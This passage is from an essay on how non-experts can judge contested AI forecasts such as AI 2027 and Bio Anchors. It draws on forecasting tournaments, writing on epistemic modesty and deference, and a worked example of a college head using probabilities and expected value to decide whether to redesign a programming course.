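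In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason for doubt. A cognitive island is a field where outsiders have no independent test of expertise, so you need some expertise yourself to recognise an expert. Nguyen's examples include moral and aesthetic judgement. Someone with poor judgement in such a field will tend to choose poor advisers, learn from them and then choose even worse ones.

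Anyone can check a benchmark forecast by looking up the scores. But if someone gives extinction a 10% chance this century, no result that people live to see will show whether 10% was a good estimate. The hope is that forecasters who do well on questions we can check also do better on questions we can't.

In the tournament, the most direct test of this so far, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are better judges of AI risk, because how fast AI improves and how dangerous it will be are different questions.

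Epoch AI found something similar on timelines. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted the results of 2025 about equally well. One explanation is that many people with long timelines think benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do real work, not that progress on them will be slow. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines, disagree mainly about how good a guide benchmarks are. As long as both sides expect the same scores, a reader can't use next year's scores to decide which of them to believe.

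A reader who commented on Second Thoughts objected to the grading of AI 2027 on the grounds that the scenario combines two stories, one of steady improvement until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap in which AI takes over most office work. Getting the first right, the reader argued, doesn't imply that the second is right. Lifland thinks there will be evidence to distinguish the two views before AI becomes that powerful, but that it will need careful interpretation. Collier raised a similar worry with Kokotajlo, asking how much his 2021 record should make her believe AI 2027. He answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He said AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological changes, including AI systems that learn continuously and an intelligence explosion, so he expects it to be harder to get right.

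Tests of AI forecasting systems show that a skill can fail to carry over even to a fairly similar kind of question, though people may not have the same weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse.

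You can roughly estimate how much a track record in one area should count in another. Suppose a forecaster's record leads you to put the odds at 10 to 1 that she predicts benchmarks better than her rival. You think there is a 20% chance that this skill carries over to long-run risk, and if it doesn't, you think either forecaster is equally likely to be the better guide. The chance that she is the better guide to long-run risk is then 0.2 × (10/11) + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 58%.

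Zvi Mowshowitz would give past records even less weight. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after the AI Futures Project had again shortened its timelines, he says that past failed predictions are not what matters and that people should attend to what happens next. That is good advice for readers who can weigh the new evidence themselves, but lay readers often can't, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can check.

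More useful records may come from questions between benchmarks and catastrophe. The tournament's next set of answers is due in 2030 and includes the share of people in work and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%, so if it happens, it will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by 0.99 to 0.91, which is less than 1.1 to 1.

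## Arriving at a degree of belief and a decision

After checking what they can, a reader still has to decide what to believe about the forecast and what to do about it. The example in this section uses invented numbers. The head of a small college that teaches programming has read a forecast, based on a formal model, that AI will take over most paid coding work by the end of 2030. A critic says one of the model's equations is wrong. The head can't check the equation, but after following the dispute she makes four estimates:

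- The critic's technical claim is 85% likely to be right.
- If it is right, there is a 40% chance that it undoes the headline result.
- If the headline result stands, AI is 35% likely to take over coding by the deadline.
- If the headline result falls, other evidence, such as how fast local employers are adopting coding tools, makes this 10% likely.

She got the 85% by starting undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. An AI checker she had tested on planted errors reported the same mistake, which she counted as a ratio of 3.5. The critic also seemed to win the exchange with the author, which she counted as 1.6. The resulting odds are 5.6 to 1, or about 85%. The 35% is her own belief rather than the model's output, because the model may have undiscovered faults.

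### The combined calculation

The chance that the critique undoes the headline result is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, so the result stands with probability 0.66. Her belief that AI will take over coding by the deadline is then

0.66 × 0.35 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.265

or about 27%. Before the critique it was 35%. A reader who thinks "the critic is probably right, so I can forget about this" has in effect gone from 35% to zero. But a correct objection may leave the result standing, and even if the result falls, the event can still happen for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

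Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a calculation like this is necessary. When an expert calculates a probability, they argue, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is watertight. The theory could be wrong, the model could represent it badly, or someone could have slipped in the arithmetic. To allow for this, you add up both cases:

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

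"Probing the Improbable" is mainly about very small risks, and its test case is the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were, then the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in 10 million. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, so nearly all the danger comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

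The college head's version assumes that the headline result either holds or fails completely, but many corrections only shift a result. For example, fixing the bug in AI 2027's speed-up formula moved the median by about nine months. She could allow for this by splitting the case where the critic is right into three: a 40% chance that the result fails, a 30% chance that it weakens so that the event is 25% likely, and a 30% chance that it doesn't change. Her answer would then be 24%.

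### Which estimate matters most

The table shows what happens to the 27% when she changes one estimate and leaves the others alone.

| Estimate changed | Values tried | Resulting belief | Effect of raising it by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical claim is right | 60%, 99% | 29%, 25% | down 1.0 point |
| A correct claim undoes the result | 10%, 90% | 33%, 16% | down 2.1 points |
| The event happens if the result stands | 20%, 60% | 17%, 43% | up 6.6 points |
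| The event happens if the result falls | 2%, 25% | 24%, 32% | up 3.4 points |

The technical claim matters least, although it is the part that takes mathematics to judge. Her belief would be 25% if she knew the critic was right about the equation and 35% if she knew the critic was wrong. Her degree of belief assuming the result stands matters most, and she can improve that estimate without mathematics by looking at other forecasts and the forecasters' past records.

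The ranking depends on her numbers. If a correct claim were certain to undo the result, the equation would matter much more, since her belief would range from 10% to 35% depending on who was right. The table is therefore worth redoing for each dispute.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second critic publishes an objection, and the head again sees a 34% chance that it undoes the result. If the objection concerns a separate flaw, the result survives both objections with probability 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%, and her belief falls to 21%. If the second critic only repeats the first critic's point, her belief should stay at 27%. If five critics all make the same point and she counts them as five separate objections, her belief falls to 13% instead of staying at 27%.

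The same mistake can raise her belief. Suppose she finds three published forecasts that average 30%, and uses that figure instead of 10% for the case where the model's result doesn't hold. Her answer becomes 33%. But if all three forecasts use the disputed model's growth rate, she can't rely on them in that case. For each piece of evidence, she can ask whether it would still count if the model were wrong.

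One person's opinion can also include another's, so an average can count the same opinion more than once. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example. Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie, judging by themselves, each think it is 40% likely. The average is 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% because she respects Adam's judgement, and reports that figure, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion is now counted one and a half times. If Charlie does the same, the average rises to 67%.

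To prevent this, Lewis suggests that people keep two numbers for how strongly they believe a claim, one based on their own judgment alone and one that also takes other people's views into account. The first is usually more helpful to publish, and the second is the one to act on. When you consult a specialist, you can ask what they would think if they had heard nobody else's opinion.

### Deferring to experts

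If you keep two numbers, you still have to decide how far apart they should be, and careful thinkers disagree about this. Lewis thinks your own opinion should count for no more than any other equally able person's. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour his own opinion, so he should say 60% too.

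The opinions of experts who know more than you deserve more weight than those of an equal. Lewis compares relying on your own judgment instead to reading a sundial when an atomic clock is available. His rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer and believe them if they agree. If they don't, you should have little confidence in any answer.

Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three ways to approach a public controversy. You can adopt the view of most experts, give up on finding the answer, or weigh the arguments yourself, as philosophy textbooks recommend. If you could use only one of two instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, you would use the better one, even if the worse one was your own eyes. So where experts agree, Huemer recommends accepting their view. Where they disagree,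 he recommends suspending judgement, because even their advantages haven't made them reliable and an ordinary person is unlikely to do better.

You could instead use both instruments. If their errors are independent and both give the same answer, the odds in its favour are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. If their answers differ, the better instrument's answer is still 73% likely to be right. The weaker instrument never changes the verdict, only how confident you should be. Huemer objects to such compromises because people give their own impressions too much weight, so the small gain isn't worth the risk. He makes an exception when you have good reason to think that bias has kept many experts from seriously weighing the arguments, and that you would do better.

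The harder problem for both of them, which Lewis raises himself, is deciding who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would generally have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Someone who wanted to defer first had to work out whether the question was about explosives or physics. Lewis suggests looking at whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both decided. He admits that choosing the right experts can closely resemble judging the question yourself.

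Too much deference may also make a group less accurate. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average so far. The group approached the right answer more slowly when people deferred more. Individual guesses were most accurate when people based about 78% of each guess on the average. The simulations were unpublished, and the commenter warned that the results depended on the modelling assumptions.

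Neither rule helps the college head much. The specialists disagree, so Huemer would have her suspend judgement, but she still has to choose next year's syllabus.

### Relying on your own judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Bio Anchors, thinks people should rely more on arguments and less on authority. If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a claim about rocks without supporting it, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, there is at most a slight reason to favor the geologist.

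Experts' opinions are evidence because good arguments tend to persuade experts. Once you know the arguments, the opinions add little. Yudkowsky compares this to a pavement made slippery by a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on, so if you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change that.

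Yudkowsky also thinks that institutions often have incentives that keep them from finding or adopting the best answer, so a careful outsider can sometimes do better. In the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduces this view to the claims that there are a fair number of such cases and that people like Yudkowsky can reliably identify them.

The second claim is easier to doubt. Lewis has looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and thinks their bold guesses succeed more often than chance but less than half the time. In the discussion, he credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI, and little else, while another participant considers its record very strong. Settling this would take a systematic count rather than a few examples on either side.

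Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the listener knows enough to understand the technical arguments, and the college head doesn't. Without that knowledge, Yudkowsky says, the arguments are just impressive noises. He also grants that an authority may know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. But a lay reader does know enough to judge some claims. If she has opened a cited source and the number isn't there, a professor's assurance that the citation is fine should hardly affect her.

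### Refusing to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who reinterpreted ancient history as shaped by cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had believed it, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth when he read similar writers, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he has since deferred to professors on the subject.

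Alexander's reasoning follows from the likelihood ratio. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, the ratio is 1 and you should keep your earlier belief. He applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. He admits that although people who never learn this defence are more likely to end up with absurd beliefs, they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

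This works well for ancient history, where there is a settled academic view to fall back on, but the college head has no such view. If she refuses to be moved by either the model or the critique, she is left with the 10% from her other evidence, which may be no better. Persuasiveness can also be useful evidence. In the debate experiments, a lay judge's choice of winner on unfamiliar topics had a likelihood ratio between about 1.4 and 2.3.

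In a dispute like hers, whether she defers to experts or trusts her own judgment may matter less than people who argue over that choice assume. Suppose she finds three well-qualified specialists who put the event at 15%, 20% and 40%. Her estimate will be 25% if she defers to them completely and 27% if she trusts herself. Refusing to consider either the model or the critique makes a much bigger difference.

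She could reasonably rely on her own judgement for claims she has checked, defer to specialists on claims they have checked, and give little weight to how convincing other claims sound. Huemer's warning about people who favour their own impressions still applies, so it would help to decide, before she hears what the specialists think, how much weight to give them.

### Models without an academic consensus

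Some critics of AI forecasting want a stricter rule, that lay people should be strongly sceptical of any predictive model unless an academic consensus supports it. They compare AI forecasts to the projections that local politicians produce for a new railway. Supporters assume many passengers and opponents assume few. Putting these guesses into equations doesn't make them more reliable, but residents who know nothing about traffic modelling can't find the faults in either projection.

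That is a good reason to give a new model little weight, but it leaves open what the reader should believe instead. If the college head becomes so sceptical that she gives the headline result only a 10% chance of holding up, her belief falls to 12.5%. Nine of those 12.5 points come from her own estimate of 10% for the case where the result fails, and that estimate has no academic consensus behind it either.

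Defenders of rough models reply that many decisions can't wait for better models. When titotal argued that a model should meet something like the standards of physics before anyone acts on it, Mowshowitz answered that "you don't get to punt the decisions". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of the danger before its last flight, though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities taken from experts' judgements, and this is unavoidable when doing nothing is just one of the options.

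This reply shows that the head has to act on some probability, but not that the model will improve her estimate, and a bad model could make it worse. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander suggests a sensible middle course of looking for information in forecasts but letting each one change your mind only a little.

He also warns against what he calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the idea that because a forecast of danger might be wrong, we can assume everything will be fine. A forecast can also be wrong because the danger is greater or closer than it implies. Suppose a model's dates for some dangerous AI system follow a bell curve centred on the start of 2035, with a standard deviation of three years. The chance that the system arrives before 2030 is about 5%. If a critic persuades you that the standard deviation should be six years, the chance rises to about 20%, even though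 the median stays the same.

More uncertainty can also make a danger look smaller. If the curve were centred on the start of 2028 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the chance of arrival before 2030 would be about 91%, and doubling the standard deviation would cut it to about 75%. Widening a bell curve moves the probability of arrival before a given date towards 50%, whether it started above or below. So a critic who shows only that a forecaster was overconfident hasn't shown whether you should worry more or less.

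The critique can also raise the college head's belief. If her other evidence made the event 45% likely, her belief would rise from 35% to 38%, because the disputed model would have been the main reason to expect a later date.

This argument has a limit, because if the mere possibility of a terrible outcome were enough to justify a precaution, anyone could demand any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the problem isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are part of the dispute, so a reader still has to judge whether they deserve any weight.

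### Which choices need a precise probability

A belief of 27% doesn't tell the head what to do until she considers what each choice would cost and what it would gain. In the simplest case, she pays a cost now and gets a benefit only if the event happens. The choice is worth making if

probability × benefit > cost

so the lowest probability that justifies it is the cost divided by the benefit. She is considering three choices:

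| Choice | Cost | Benefit if AI takes over coding by the deadline | Worth it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a teacher to keep up with AI coding tools | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% |
| Redesign the course | $20,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| Close the course | $60,000 | $100,000 | 60% |

Her belief is 10% if the model's result doesn't hold up and 35% if it does. At either probability, paying the teacher is worthwhile and closing the course isn't, so a colleague who thinks the model is worthless can agree with her on both decisions. The dispute matters only for the redesign, where she needs to know only whether the probability is above 20%.

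An exact probability matters more when it is close to the threshold for a decision. Suppose a reader can pay $25 now to receive $100 if an event happens. She should accept if she puts its probability at 27% and refuse if she puts it at 24%. A foundation that divides its budget among many risks also needs fairly precise probabilities, because a change in one can change where the next dollar should go.

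The benefits are also guesses. If the redesign would bring in only $60,000, its threshold would be 33% and she shouldn't do it. People often argue at length about a probability but accept the first figure anyone suggests for the benefit.

Titotal recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and paying the teacher is one. But such a plan doesn't always exist. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might take a government job now if they expect dramatic change within three years, but spend several years building expertise first if they expect it in 30. A compromise between the two could be poor in both cases. This person has to estimate, however roughly, how likely each timeline is, and accept that the choice may turn out badly.

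When a decision affects many people, there is more reason to act on the belief that takes everyone's views into account. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks economists should look for the truth independently of the consensus, but should carry out the consensus policy rather than their own if they became dictator. The college head could likewise argue publicly that the critic is wrong, but set the syllabus using the figure that allows for the chance that she herself is mistaken.

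### When a better check is worth paying for

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. At 26.5%, the redesign has an expected gain of $6,500 (0.265 × $100,000 − $20,000), so without further information she should go ahead.

Suppose a specialist could tell her for certain whether the technical claim is right. Her belief would become 25% if the claim is right and 35% if it is wrong. Both are above 20%, so the answer would not change her decision to redesign the course.

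It would be more useful to know whether the claim, if correct, undoes the headline result. Someone might find this out by correcting the equation and rerunning the model. The answer has a 40% chance of being yes. A yes would lower her belief to about 14%, so she would cancel the redesign and avoid an expected loss of $6,250. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.40 × $6,250 = $2,500.

| What she learns | Most she should pay |
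|---|---|
| Whether the technical claim is right | $0 |
| Whether the claim, if right, undoes the headline result | $2,500 |
| Whether the headline result stands | $3,400 |
| The same, from a specialist who is right 80% of the time | about $740 |

The last row shows how much value a check loses when it might be wrong. If this specialist tells her that the result does not hold, her belief drops only to about 18%, just below the threshold, so cancelling the redesign saves her little.

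These figures depend on the decision as well as on the dispute. If the redesign cost $30,000, the threshold would be 30% and she would currently decide against it. Learning that the critic was wrong would change her mind, so checking the technical claim would then be worth up to $750.

Waiting for a check can cost money on top of the fee. If waiting for the specialist meant teaching an outdated course for another term, at a cost of $5,000, she should decide now, because even a perfect answer about the headline result is worth only $3,400. If she could try the new material with one class for $2,000, she might not have to choose yet between the full redesign and the old course.
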